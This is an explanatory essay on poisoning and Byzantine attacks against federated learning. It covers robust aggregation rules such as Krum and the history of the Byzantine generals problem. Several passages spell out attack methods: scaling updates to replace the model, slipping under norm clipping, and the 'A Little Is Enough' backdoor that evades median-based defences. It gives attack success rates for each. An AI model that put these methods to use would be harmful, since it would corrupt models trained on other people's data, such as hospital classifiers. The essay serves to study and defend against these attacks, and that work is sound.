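A robust rule is not always the best choice against bad data. Peng and Li (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, proved that when attackers can change only labels, the plain average does better than leading robust rules if the clients' data differ enough. This is probably because false labels produce only moderately bad updates, while a robust rule also discards honest updates from unusual clients. Their result is compatible with that of Farhadkhani and colleagues, who let the attacker choose the whole dataset, including the inputs.

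### Unequal performance on new data

A hospital needs the classifier to work on new patients as well as fit the honest clients' existing data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) compares how the two kinds of attack affect this ability to generalise. It uses uniform stability, a measure of how much the loss on any input can change if one honest training example is replaced. A model that depends heavily on single examples may do much worse on new data than on its training data.

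Their server uses a robust rule called SMEA. With $q$ malicious clients out of $n$, SMEA looks for the group of $n-q$ updates that vary least, and averages them. For convex losses, and leaving out constants and a factor common to both, the malicious clients add instability of order

$$\frac{q}{n-q}\ \text{ under data poisoning,}\qquad\text{and at least}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{q}{n-2q}}\ \text{ under arbitrary updates.}$$

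The second expression holds when at least a third but fewer than half of the clients are malicious. With 49 malicious clients out of 100, the first expression is just under 1 and the second is just under 5. These values show how the gap widens as the attackers approach a majority, but they are not predictions because the expressions omit constants.

The gap has two causes. First, clients that send arbitrary updates can see everything the others send and react to it. In the proof, they detect a change in a single honest example and switch to completely different updates, so this one example determines which way the shared model moves. Clients with poisoned data cannot do this because they must choose their data before training starts. Second, these clients still send gradients of the same loss, which limits the size of their updates.

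The authors then constructed a learning problem in which this instability directly worsens performance on new data. They also simulated it with 15 clients, one to seven of them malicious. Arbitrary updates did more harm throughout, even when fewer than a third of the clients were malicious. It is still unknown whether the gap below one third is more than a constant factor. For ten hospitals, the separation theorem applies only when exactly four are malicious, so it doesn't cover any of the five cases.

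### Do the theorems conflict?

The three results cover different questions. The 2022 theorem describes which final models one client can reach when the server has no robust rule. The 2024 paper examines how well the best defence can fit the honest clients' data, and the 2025 paper examines how well a robustly trained model generalises to new data.

Boudou and colleagues explain why the last two, which seem closest to a contradiction, are consistent. To fit the data, the server must find a good direction for the next step, and the worst poisoned data can mislead it about as badly as the worst arbitrary update. Generalisation depends on how sensitive training is to single examples, and here an attacker gains a lot from being able to react during training. In the 2024 paper, honest clients also draw fresh examples at every step, so there is no fixed training set to overfit.

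In 2019, Kairouz and colleagues conjectured that model poisoning was provably stronger than data poisoning, but they knew of no formal result. The conjecture now looks right for generalisation, at least with convex losses and many malicious clients. For fitting the honest data, the 2024 result shows that model poisoning has at most a constant-factor advantage in the final error, under that result's assumptions. The 2022 equivalence and the 2025 separation both concern convex losses, so neither settles the question for the deep networks that hospitals would normally train.

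### Which is the bigger threat in practice?

*XFED* (2026), which presents a model-poisoning attack, cites earlier work to argue that data poisoning does little to reduce the shared model's accuracy. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* cites evidence that averaging can dilute the effect of wrong labels. *PoiCGAN* (2026), which presents a data-poisoning attack, argues that model poisoning is far less practical because it takes more resources, needs more access to the system and is easier to detect. *XFED* and *PoiCGAN* each favour the kind of attack they present, but both arguments are plausible. An attacker with full control of a client can do more damage, but fewer attackers have that control, and a strange update is easier to spot than a strange dataset because the server never sees the data.

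Results from Dao and colleagues show that the more powerful kind of attack is not always harder to stop. When the server used the trimmed mean, malicious clients that sent enlarged updates in a single round had an attack success rate of only 0.8 per cent on photographs, while those that simply trained on images with a fixed trigger over many rounds reached 82.6 per cent. With Krum, the enlarged updates reached 75.8 per cent and the ordinary ones 5.1 per cent. Krum picked the enlarged updates because they were so similar to one another.

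The distinction also matters for defences that check a client's work. Boudou and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let a client prove cryptographically that it computed its update correctly from a dataset it committed to earlier, without revealing the data. Such a proof would stop the attacks in cases 1 and 4 and catch the scrambled update in case 5. It would not stop the attacks in cases 2 and 3, where the client runs the prescribed program.

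### Combining method and goal

An attacker can use either method for either goal. *GShield* (2025) and Sun and colleagues both classify attacks in these two ways at once, which gives four combinations:

| | Untargeted | Targeted, including backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| **Data poisoning** | Flipping all labels (case 2) | Training on images with a trigger (case 3) |
| **Model poisoning** | Sign flipping; sending random numbers (case 1) | Model replacement (case 4) |

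Model poisoning can also be targeted without a trigger. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), a single malicious client manipulates its updates so that the shared model misclassifies inputs chosen in advance. The paper states that the attacker is not trying to stop the model from converging.

Some authors mention only two of the four combinations, untargeted model poisoning and targeted data poisoning. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) test a defence against label flipping, which they describe as targeted data poisoning, and against sign flipping and added random noise, which they describe as untargeted model poisoning. They call the last two "Byzantine attacks". The same four researchers use the same pairing in *FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues,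 2025), published that month, where they test label flipping and random noise but not sign flipping.

The pairing leaves out untargeted data poisoning, as in case 2, and targeted model poisoning, as in case 4. It is understandable, since random noise is an easy way to ruin a model and a trigger is easy to plant through the data, but it could lead a reader to think that anyone who tampers with updates wants to wreck the model. Model replacement involves tampering with updates, yet it is designed to keep the model accurate.

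The label flipping in these two papers is also not targeted in the usual sense. The malicious clients reverse the order of the labels, as in case 2, so with ten classes 0 becomes 9, 1 becomes 8 and so on, and every label is wrong. The authors define a targeted attack as one on particular participants, whereas most of the federated learning literature uses the term for an attack on particular inputs. The term is odd even by the authors' definition, because false labels for every class damage the model that all participants share.

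All the attacks in both papers are therefore untargeted by the usual definitions. This matters because both defences favour client models with a low loss on a trusted dataset held by the server. The client in case 3 returns a model that still classifies ordinary scans well, so it could easily pass. The experiments don't test this kind of attack, although the phrase "targeted data poisoning" suggests that they do.

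### Where data poisoning ends and model poisoning begins

In case 4, the attacker combines the two methods by training on poisoned data and then multiplying the update by ten. Model poisoning is a sensible name for the whole attack, because someone who controls only the data could not carry it out.

Sun and colleagues studied a less conspicuous version of the attack, against servers that shrink any update longer than some limit $M$. The attacker trains on the poisoned data but keeps the change to the model shorter than $M/\beta$, then multiplies it by $\beta$, the factor needed to cancel the averaging. The final update is no longer than $M$, so the server doesn't shrink it. In their experiments $\beta$ was about 30, so a limit of 3 restricted the change to about 0.1 before multiplication, which was too small for the attack to work well. Most honest updates were shorter than 2, so the limit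 hardly affected them.

Authors disagree on whether model poisoning includes attacks that change how a client trains but send the resulting update unaltered. Kairouz and colleagues define model update poisoning as altering the updates that clients send. Dao and colleagues also include manipulating the training process, and *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) describes model poisoning as directly altering the learning process.

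The wider definition seems better. If a client takes a single training step, raising its learning rate tenfold produces exactly the same update as training normally and then multiplying the update by ten. A definition limited to direct edits would put these two attacks in different categories, although they need the same control over the client's software and the server cannot tell them apart.

Some attacks are hard to classify even under the wider definition. In the experiments that Dao and colleagues class as data poisoning, the attacker puts exactly 20 poisoned images into every batch of 64, which requires control over how the program forms its batches. An attacker who controlled only the stored data could get nearly the same effect by poisoning about 31 per cent of the images, so the label is only slightly misleading here.

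Other authors separate the two kinds of poisoning differently. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* defines data poisoning broadly enough to include altering the parameters a client sends, which would cover case 4 and even case 1. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) defines model poisoning by its purpose, as an attempt to give the shared model the attacker's learning targets. By that definition, the backdoor in case 3 would be model poisoning too.

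Some authors use "Byzantine" for the method of attack and not the goal. *RobustFed* (2021) contrasts data poisoning with a "Byzantine attack", in which the client directly changes the parameters it uploads. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) likewise mentions Byzantine clients when describing model poisoning but not when describing data poisoning. In this usage, the backdoor in case 4 is Byzantine and the label flipping in case 2 is not. We would expect the reverse if the word meant an attack that ruins the whole model.

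Farhadkhani and colleagues also treat "Byzantine failure" and "model poisoning" as synonyms in their 2024 paper, but they include data poisoning in this category. For them, a Byzantine client may send anything, including an update it computed correctly from bad data. By their usage, case 2 is Byzantine, and so is the memory fault in case 5, since they count accidental hardware faults as well as attacks.

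## What "Byzantine" meant before federated learning

Computer scientists first needed the word "Byzantine" for a problem close to the hardware fault in case 5. In the 1970s, engineers at the American research institute SRI were designing SIFT, an aircraft control computer that had to keep working when one of its parts failed. According to *The Consensus Problem in Fault-Tolerant Computing* (Barborak, Malek and Dahbura, 1993), a survey of the field, one difficulty was keeping several clocks in step when one was faulty. The engineers assumed nothing about how a faulty clock would behave, and they proved that masking its effects required at least three good clocks.

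Two good clocks are not enough to tolerate a bad one, even though they outnumber it, because the bad clock can show each of them a different time. Pease, Shostak and Lamport worked out the general problem in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980). Lamport later recalled that before this paper, people generally assumed a system of three processors could tolerate a fault in one of them.

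### Three generals and one traitor

Two years later, the same three researchers retold the problem as a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). Several divisions of an army surround a city, each under its own general, and the generals can communicate only by messenger. Some of them may be traitors. The loyal generals need a method that meets two conditions:

- **Condition A:** all loyal generals choose the same plan.
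- **Condition B:** a small number of traitors cannot make them choose a bad plan.

To choose a plan, each general tells the others his opinion, and they combine the opinions, for example by majority vote. This works only if every loyal general has the same list of opinions. "The Byzantine Generals Problem" therefore considers one general's message at a time, calling the sender the commander and the others lieutenants. It requires that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order (IC1) and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent (IC2).

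Suppose three generals, a commander and two lieutenants, exchange unsigned messages, so a traitor can lie about what someone else said. The commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was "retreat". IC2 requires loyal lieutenants to obey a loyal commander, so Lieutenant 1 must attack.

Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 is loyal and truthfully reports the order to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has received the same messages as before, "attack" from the commander and "he said retreat" from Lieutenant 2, and so must attack again. Lieutenant 2 must likewise obey the order to retreat, because the commander might be loyal and Lieutenant 1 might be lying. One loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats, which violates IC1.

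Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, because equally plausible "proofs" in this area have turned out to be wrong. They refer readers to the 1980 paper for a rigorous proof.

### Why more than two-thirds must be loyal

Adding a fourth general solves the problem. The three lieutenants tell each other what order they received, and each follows the majority of the order he received and the two reported to him. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant has at least two true reports of the commander's order, counting his own, and at most one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and report their orders truthfully, so they compare the same three orders and make the same choice, whatever the commander sent.

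Coping with $m$ traitors takes at least $3m+1$ generals, so more than two-thirds must be loyal. The proof is by contradiction. If some method let $3m$ generals cope with $m$ traitors, three generals could use it by each playing the parts of $m$ of the $3m$ generals. A single traitor among the three would control only $m$ parts, so the method would let three generals cope with one traitor, which is impossible.

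More than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal even if agreement only has to be approximate, for example if the loyal lieutenants only have to attack within ten minutes of one another. With unforgeable signatures, however, the problem has a solution for any number of traitors. In the three-general example, a lying lieutenant could not produce an order to retreat signed by the commander, and a commander who signed two different orders would be exposed as soon as the lieutenants compared them.

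### Where the name came from

Lamport explains the name in a note on the 1982 paper. He believed the dining philosophers problem had received more attention than it deserved because it came with a story, and he wanted a story for this problem too. He took the generals from the "Chinese Generals Problem", in which two generals try to coordinate an attack through messengers who might never arrive.

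Lamport wanted to give the generals a nationality that would not offend any readers. Albania was then almost completely closed to the outside world, so he called the paper *The Albanian Generals Problem*. Jack Goldberg pointed out that there were Albanians outside Albania and that the country might not stay closed. Lamport then thought of "Byzantine", which he calls "obviously more appropriate", presumably because the word already suggested intrigue and the empire no longer existed. In the published proof of the two-thirds threshold, the $3m$ imaginary generals are still Albanian, and the three generals who simulate them are Byzantine.

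Lamport writes that the paper's main purpose was to give the problem its new name. The paper also contained some new results, including a simpler description of the general algorithm and an extension to networks in which some generals cannot reach each other directly.

The name therefore comes from a story and does not describe what an attacker wants. The traitors in the story try to prevent agreement, but the algorithm has to work whatever they do. The paper's section on real computers covers both random malfunctions and processors controlled by a "malicious intelligence".

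### Conflicting messages or arbitrary behaviour

Lamport and colleagues first describe components that "give conflicting information to different parts of the system", but they also write that traitors "may do anything they wish". Later authors based a separate definition on each description.

*Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* (Driscoll, Hall and colleagues, 2003) defines a Byzantine fault as one that presents different symptoms to different observers. It covers safety-critical electronics and describes such faults that nearly led to the grounding of a type of airliner. A Byzantine fault can occur without an attacker; the 1982 paper gives the example of a weak signal on a shared wire, which some processors read as a 0 and others as a 1.

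Some researchers who study networks of sensors or robots make the same distinction. *Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries Using Only Local Information* (2012) states that "malicious" and "Byzantine" nodes differ only in whether they can send different messages to different neighbours. A hacked sensor that broadcasts false readings by radio is malicious in this sense but not Byzantine, because all its neighbours receive the same reading.

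Barborak and colleagues use the other definition, in which Byzantine faults are "the universal fault set", which includes every fault possible in the system. They arrange faults in nested classes, each containing all the ones before it. The table lists these classes from most to least restricted, with examples from the ten hospitals.

| Class of fault | What the faulty machine may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
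| Fail-stop | Stop and alert the others | A hospital's computer shuts down and notifies the server |
| Crash | Halt or lose its internal state | The computer loses power without warning |
| Omission | Miss a deadline or fail to start a task | The hospital sends no update in one round |
| Timing | Finish too early, too late or never | The update arrives after the round has closed |
| Incorrect computation | Give a wrong result from correct inputs | A faulty chip miscalculates the update |
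| Authenticated Byzantine | Anything except altering a signed message undetected | The hospital signs two different updates and sends them to two servers |
| Byzantine | Anything | The hospital passes on another hospital's unsigned update with the numbers changed |

The nesting is useful because a method that tolerates one class also tolerates every class above it in the table. Designers who cannot predict how a machine will fail can be safe by designing for the last class, but this requires extra machines and messages. University courses still teach such lists. Wismüller's *Distributed Systems* course, for example, goes from crashes through omissions and timing failures to Byzantine failures, which he describes as "random answers at arbitrary time".

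Even under the wider definition, the last classes in this scheme are worse than the earlier ones partly because a faulty component can send conflicting messages to different observers. Barborak and colleagues explain that incorrect computation is a narrower class than Byzantine faults because the error looks the same to all outside observers.

*Resilient consensus for multi-agent systems subject to differential privacy requirements* (2018) counts an agent as Byzantine if it meets either definition, by sending different values to different neighbours or by breaking the rule for updating its own value. Every malicious agent is therefore also Byzantine, so the radio sensor with false readings is Byzantine in the 2018 paper but not in the 2012 one.

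### With one trusted server

In ordinary federated learning, each hospital sends its update to one server, so it has no other observer to mislead. The hospitals also do not need to agree among themselves, because the server computes one model and sends it to all of them. None of the five cases involves conflicting messages, so none is Byzantine by Driscoll and colleagues' definition.

All five cases are Byzantine by the definition of Barborak and colleagues, which excludes nothing. Blanchard and colleagues brought the word into machine learning in 2017 with the same sense, using it for any arbitrary behaviour by a client. Cases 1, 4 and 5 also fit the narrower class of incorrect computation, because the client returns a wrong result to a single observer. Cases 2 and 3 fit that class less easily, because the client runs the prescribed program correctly on false data.

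Of the two conditions from 1982, a trusted server satisfies condition A, because every hospital receives the same model however badly the tenth behaves. The two-thirds threshold no longer applies either. With four malicious hospitals out of ten, one more than the generals could tolerate, the median of each parameter still lies between the smallest and largest honest values.

The remaining condition, B, is that a few traitors cannot cause a bad decision. Lamport and colleagues did not try to define this condition formally, because they would have had to specify what a bad plan is. They suggested combining the generals' opinions by "a robust method", such as a majority vote. Robust aggregation does the same job for updates, but its designers have to define what counts as a bad result.

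In *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025) compare several validity conditions from distributed computing. Under "strong validity", if all honest clients send the same update, the server must output that update. This guarantees little in practice because honest updates are almost never identical. They prove that a rule can satisfy strong validity and still end up arbitrarily far from the honest average, relative to how much the possible averages differ. "Box validity" requires the result for each parameter to lie between the smallest and largest honest values, and they prove that this does limit the distance. In the earlier example, where nine hospitals send +1 and the tenth sends −59, box validity allows only +1, so the plain average of −5 fails.

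A stricter condition, "convex validity", requires the whole result to be a weighted average of honest updates, with no negative weights. To guarantee it against $t$ malicious clients, a server needs more than $(d+1)t$ clients, where $d$ is the number of parameters. For the small digit recogniser with 199,210 parameters, guarding against one malicious client would take more than 199,211 clients in total. The paper therefore describes this condition as of theoretical interest only.

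A solution to the original problem would not help much against poisoned data. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their algorithms can only ensure that every processor uses the same values. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022) describes a similar limit, where a node can change its own starting value, then follow the rules and influence the result without being caught. The hospital in case 3 does much the same when it adds scans with a white square to its data and then trains as prescribed.

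### Can a client be inconsistent over time?

Someone who prefers the definition based on conflicting messages could reply that a client reports to the server many times. It might send honest updates for 99 rounds and a backdoored one in the hundredth, and so show the server different symptoms at different times. Blanton's lecture slides *Byzantine Agreement* (2026) support this reading. He first defines a Byzantine failure as different behaviour to different observers, but later adds that a process may also appear different "at different times".

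But honest updates also change from round to round, because the shared model changes and the clients train on different batches, so a difference between two rounds is not a symptom of anything. It also doesn't cause the harm that the traitorous commander caused, where two loyal lieutenants acted on different orders at the same moment. The server receives both updates, can identify which came first, and sends every hospital a model that reflects both.

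*Resilient Consensus Against Mobile Malicious Agents* (2020) distinguishes "malicious" from "Byzantine" nodes. A node that changes its value arbitrarily over time is only malicious if it sends all its neighbours the same value at each step, but Byzantine if it can send them different values in the same step.

The reply also has the odd implication that an attacker who poisons only one round is Byzantine, but one who poisons every round in the same way is not. Changing behaviour does matter to a defence that scores clients on their past updates, since a client could earn a good score before it attacks. But the wider definition already covers this attacker, because arbitrary behaviour includes behaving well for a while.

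### Training without a trusted server

The original problem returns when there is more than one server. A single server can break down, or an attacker can take it over and write anything into the final model. *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) therefore replaces it with several servers that don't have to trust one another. Every client sends its gradient to all the servers, and every server sends its copy of the model to all the clients.

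A malicious hospital can now send +1 to one server and −59 to another. If each server simply averages what it receives, two honest servers end up with different models. A malicious server can also send a different model to each hospital. Both attacks are Byzantine even by the definition of Driscoll and colleagues.

The classical remedy is to have the servers agree on every update and on the order in which to apply them. El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider this impractical for machine learning, because gradients and models can be hundreds of megabytes in size and the servers would have to exchange them constantly. Their algorithm, ByzSGD, allows the servers' copies to differ a little:

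1. Each server combines the gradients it receives with a robust rule and updates its own copy of the model.
2. The servers continue in this way for a while without communicating with each other, and their copies drift apart.
3. From time to time they exchange copies, and each server takes a median, which brings the honest copies closer together again.

The ByzSGD paper argues that training is "easier than consensus" because the servers need a good final model, not identical copies at every step. This claim has theoretical support. Barborak and colleagues cite a 1985 proof by Fischer and others that, without some form of synchronisation, a single crash is enough to make consensus impossible. ByzSGD, by contrast, works with no limit on how long messages take, although its convergence proof assumes that honest servers can eventually reach each other.

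ByzSGD needs at least $3f+1$ clients to tolerate $f$ malicious ones. This is the same threshold as in the generals problem, but for a different reason. A server cannot distinguish a silent client from a slow one, so it can wait for at most $n-f$ of the $n$ gradients. Up to $f$ of the gradients it receives may be malicious, so it needs at least $2f+1$ for the honest ones to form a majority. So $n-f \ge 2f+1$, which gives $n \ge 3f+1$. The corresponding minimum for servers is $3f+2$. A group of ten hospitals could tolerate three malicious members, and would need five servers to tolerate one malicious server.

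In tests, ByzSGD had a convergence overhead of about 32 per cent and a throughput overhead of 24 to 220 per cent compared with ordinary training in TensorFlow, a standard machine-learning program. The proof assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution, which hospitals with different patients would not satisfy.

A hospital can also send conflicting messages in peer-to-peer training, where the hospitals have no server and send updates directly to each other. *Reputation-Based Byzantine-Resilient Vector Consensus without Prespecified Fault Bounds* (2026) describes malicious nodes that send "arbitrary or inconsistent messages" to their neighbours and so prevent the honest ones from agreeing. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Peer-to-Peer Distributed Gradient-Descent* (2021) calls this setting harder than one with a trustworthy server, even when every node can communicate with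 every other.

Nodes can imitate a trusted server if they are all directly connected and fewer than a third of them are faulty. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) explains that they can do this with Byzantine broadcast, a solution to the generals problem. Each hospital takes a turn as commander and sends its update as the "order". All honest hospitals then hold the same ten updates, and if each applies the same trimmed mean, they get the same model.

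With ten hospitals, three of them malicious, the 1982 algorithm for unsigned messages needs four rounds of messages to broadcast one update. The last round alone takes $9 \times 8 \times 7 \times 6 = 3{,}024$ messages, each containing a full copy of the update, and every round of training requires ten such broadcasts. Later algorithms need far fewer messages, but they all still do work that a trusted server makes unnecessary.

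## "Byzantine" as any arbitrary behaviour by a client

The broad meaning of "Byzantine" entered machine learning through four researchers in Lausanne. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, asked how to keep training going when some of the machines involved misbehave. They had large computations in mind, such as a Google image classifier trained on 16,000 processors, and not private data held by phones or hospitals. But their model has the same shape as federated learning, with one reliable server and $n$ clients, which they call workers. Up to $f$ of the clients are Byzantine. Each round has four steps:

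1. The server sends the current parameters to every client.
2. Each correct client draws some examples at random from the common data and computes a gradient. The result is noisy, but on average it equals the true gradient.
3. Each Byzantine client sends any vector at all. The Byzantine clients know the server's rule and everything the correct clients send, and they can coordinate.
4. The server combines the $n$ vectors into one and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction.

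If a client sends nothing, the server treats its vector as a list of zeros.

In this model, a Byzantine client can have any aim, such as ruining the trained model or planting a backdoor, or no aim at all. The causes Blanchard and colleagues mention are "stalled processes" and biases in how the data are distributed among the machines, neither of which requires an attacker.

### Why no weighted average is safe

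The paper's first result is that a server cannot tolerate even one Byzantine client if it combines the vectors with fixed weights. Let $V_i$ be the vector from client $i$ and $\lambda_i$ its weight, which can be any number except zero. The server computes

$$F = \lambda_1 V_1 + \lambda_2 V_2 + \dots + \lambda_n V_n$$

Suppose client $n$ is Byzantine and wants the result to be some vector $U$. It sends

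$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\lambda_i V_i\Big)$$

When the server multiplies this by $\lambda_n$ and adds the other terms, those terms cancel, leaving $F = U$. With ten hospitals, equal weights of 0.1, honest updates of 1 and a target of −5, the Byzantine client's update is −59, as in the earlier example.

Giving the suspect client a smaller weight does not help. If the tenth hospital had a weight of only 0.01 and the other nine shared 0.99, it could send −599 and get the same result. A weight of zero would work, but the server would first have to know which client is Byzantine.

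The proof holds only if the weights are fixed in advance. It does not apply to a median or a trimmed mean, because the values that clients send determine which of those values count toward the result.

### What a safe rule has to achieve

Blanchard and colleagues then defined what a better rule should do. Let $g$ be the true gradient and $G$ the random vector that a correct client sends, so that the average of $G$ is $g$. Replace any $f$ of the $n$ vectors with $B_1, \dots, B_f$, which can be anything and can depend on what the correct clients sent. Let $F$ be the server's result. For an angle $\alpha$ of at least 0 and less than 90 degrees, the rule is $(\alpha, f)$-Byzantine resilient if it always meets two conditions:

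$$\text{(i)}\quad \langle \mathbb{E}F,\, g\rangle \;\ge\; (1-\sin\alpha)\,\lVert g\rVert^2 \;>\; 0$$

$$\text{(ii)}\quad \text{for } r = 2, 3, 4,\ \ \mathbb{E}\lVert F\rVert^r \text{ is at most a linear combination of terms } \mathbb{E}\lVert G\rVert^{r_1}\cdots\mathbb{E}\lVert G\rVert^{r_{n-1}} \text{ with } r_1+\dots+r_{n-1}=r$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the randomness in training, $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the length of a vector, and $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction.

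Condition (i) requires the server's result to point, on average, in roughly the same direction as the true gradient. With a single parameter, a true gradient of 1 and $\alpha = 30°$, the average result must be at least 0.5. A plain average fails this condition because the tenth hospital forces it to −5. Condition (ii) limits how much the result can fluctuate, because a rule that is right on average but occasionally makes enormous jumps could still ruin the training.

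### Krum

Choosing the vector with the smallest total squared distance to the others copes with one Byzantine client but not with two. Suppose five correct clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and two malicious ones want the server to choose −10. One of them sends −65.2 and the other sends −10, which makes the average of all seven values −10. The average is always the point with the smallest total squared distance, so the server picks −10.

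Another idea is to check every group of $n-f$ vectors and keep the most compact one. This is more robust but far too slow. With 100 clients and $f = 30$, there are about $3 \times 10^{25}$ groups.

Krum combines the two ideas. Its inventors named it after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire. It works as follows:

1. For each client, the server finds the $n-f-2$ other vectors closest to the one that client sent.
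2. It adds up the squared distances to those vectors. The total is the client's score.
3. It uses the vector with the lowest score and discards the rest. If there is a tie, it takes the client with the smallest identification number.

For 100 clients, this requires only 4,950 distances. To see the rule at work, suppose the same five correct clients face two malicious ones that both send −10. The plain average is about −2.1, which would push the parameter the wrong way. With $n = 7$ and $f = 2$, each score covers the three closest vectors:

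| Value sent | Three closest other values | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.06 |
| 1.0 (two clients) | 1.0, 0.9, 1.1 | 0 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03 |
| 1.2 | 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.09 |
| −10 (two clients) | −10, 0.9, 1.0 | 0 + 118.81 + 121 = 239.81 |

Krum picks 1.0. The two malicious clients are at distance zero from each other, but each one's score also includes its distances to two more neighbours, and the only clients left are honest and far away.

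Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum is $(\alpha, f)$-Byzantine resilient if $2f + 2 < n$ and the correct clients' gradients are accurate enough. A group of ten hospitals could therefore include up to three Byzantine ones. The accuracy requirement is strict. With seven clients, two of them Byzantine, the typical error in a correct client's gradient must be less than about a seventh of the true gradient's length. If the true gradient is 1 and the typical error is 0.1, the theorem guarantees only that Krum's result is at least 0.27 on average, although Krum does much better in the example above.

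Late in training, the true gradient shrinks while the noise remains, so the requirement eventually fails. The convergence theorem therefore shows only that the parameters reach a region where the loss is "almost flat". Beyond that point, Byzantine clients can hide in the noise and influence the server's choice. Computing each gradient from 100 times as many examples would cut the noise to a tenth and shrink this region. The theorem doesn't rule out a backdoor, because a model with a backdoor can also converge.

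### From "any vector" to backdoors

The case for calling backdoor attackers Byzantine starts from this model, and a simple version goes like this:

1. A Byzantine client is one that may send any vector.
2. An update that plants a backdoor is a vector.
3. So a client that sends such an update is Byzantine.

As stated, the argument would also make honest clients Byzantine, because an honest update is also a vector. It needs the further premise, which the model assumes, that every client is either correct or Byzantine. A correct client sends an honest estimate of the true gradient, and any client that does something else is Byzantine. The hospital in case 4 multiplies its update by ten, so it is not correct. The hospital in case 3 runs the prescribed program, but on scans with a white square and false labels, so its gradient is not an honest estimate for the real data. With the extra premise,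 the argument is valid and covers all five cases.

Someone could still reject the first premise by reading "arbitrary" as "random". *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) comes close to this reading. It describes Byzantine faults as common problems in which parties "behave arbitrarily and upload random updates". It discusses these faults separately from model poisoning, and its table of threats lists backdoor and Byzantine attacks side by side. A backdoor takes careful design, so it would not be arbitrary in this sense.

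Blanchard and colleagues cannot have meant this, because their Byzantine clients see every other vector and work together, which would be useless to a client that only sent random numbers. In their definition of resilience, "any" means that the two conditions must hold for every choice of the $f$ vectors, including the worst an attacker could find. Zhang and colleagues also depart from the random reading later in the same survey, where they describe Byzantine attackers who imitate the distribution of honest updates to avoid detection.

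Under this model, correct clients all draw from the same data, so an honest children's hospital that trains on its own patients' data counts as Byzantine. Blanchard and colleagues seem to accept this, as they list biased data among the causes of Byzantine failures. But nearly every client in federated learning has unusual data of some kind, so the definition makes most honest clients Byzantine and is not much use there. Later authors therefore changed the model. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) allows honest clients to have different data, within a limit, and reserves "Byzantine" for clients that an attacker or a fault has compromised.

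A client is also Byzantine because of what it might send, whatever it has sent so far. The broad meaning therefore fits "Byzantine client" better than "Byzantine attack", which sounds like the name of a particular technique.

### One method for two goals

The broad meaning has some practical support, because *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) used almost the same procedure to stop a model from converging and to plant a backdoor in it. Earlier attackers had mostly sent vectors far from the honest ones, and the defences looked for such outliers. This attack instead changes many parameters by a small amount.

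The malicious clients first train honestly on their own data and use the results to estimate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each parameter across all clients, so they do not need to see what the honest clients send. They then calculate how far they can move from the mean before a defence would notice. Suppose 24 of 50 clients are malicious. A majority is 26, so they need two honest clients whose values are even more extreme than theirs. In a normal distribution, about 4 per cent of values, or two in 50, lie above $\mu + 1.75\sigma$. If all 24 send that value, it will probably become the median.

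What they do with this room depends on the goal:

- To prevent convergence, they send $\mu + z\sigma$ for every parameter, with $z$ as large as they can safely make it.
- To plant a backdoor, they start from $\mu$ and train the model on images with a trigger, with a penalty for moving away from $\mu$. They then cut back any parameter that has moved by more than $z\sigma$.

Baruch and colleagues tested both versions on small photographs, each with one of ten labels. For the first, a fifth of the clients were malicious and $z$ was 1. For the second, 12 of 51 clients were malicious, $z$ was 0.2, and the trigger was a bright five-by-five-pixel square in the top left corner. One of the defences, Bulyan, applies Krum repeatedly to choose a set of vectors and then takes their trimmed mean. Without an attack, the model's accuracy was 59.6 per cent.

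| Server's rule | Preventing convergence: relative fall in accuracy (%) | Backdoor: accuracy on ordinary images (%) | Backdoor: attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28 | 59.1 | 7.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 45 | 55.6 | 80.7 |
| Krum | 66 | 52.5 | 95.1 |
| Bulyan | 52 | 51.9 | 84.3 |

The plain average did best in both tests because it dilutes small changes, but it is still a poor choice because a single large vector can control the result. It also failed in another run of the backdoor attack, on handwritten digits with a larger $z$, where the attack succeeded 100 per cent of the time and accuracy stayed at 95.6 per cent. The conference version of *A little is enough* (2019) adds a test on photographs with 100 labels, where the backdoor did reduce ordinary accuracy.

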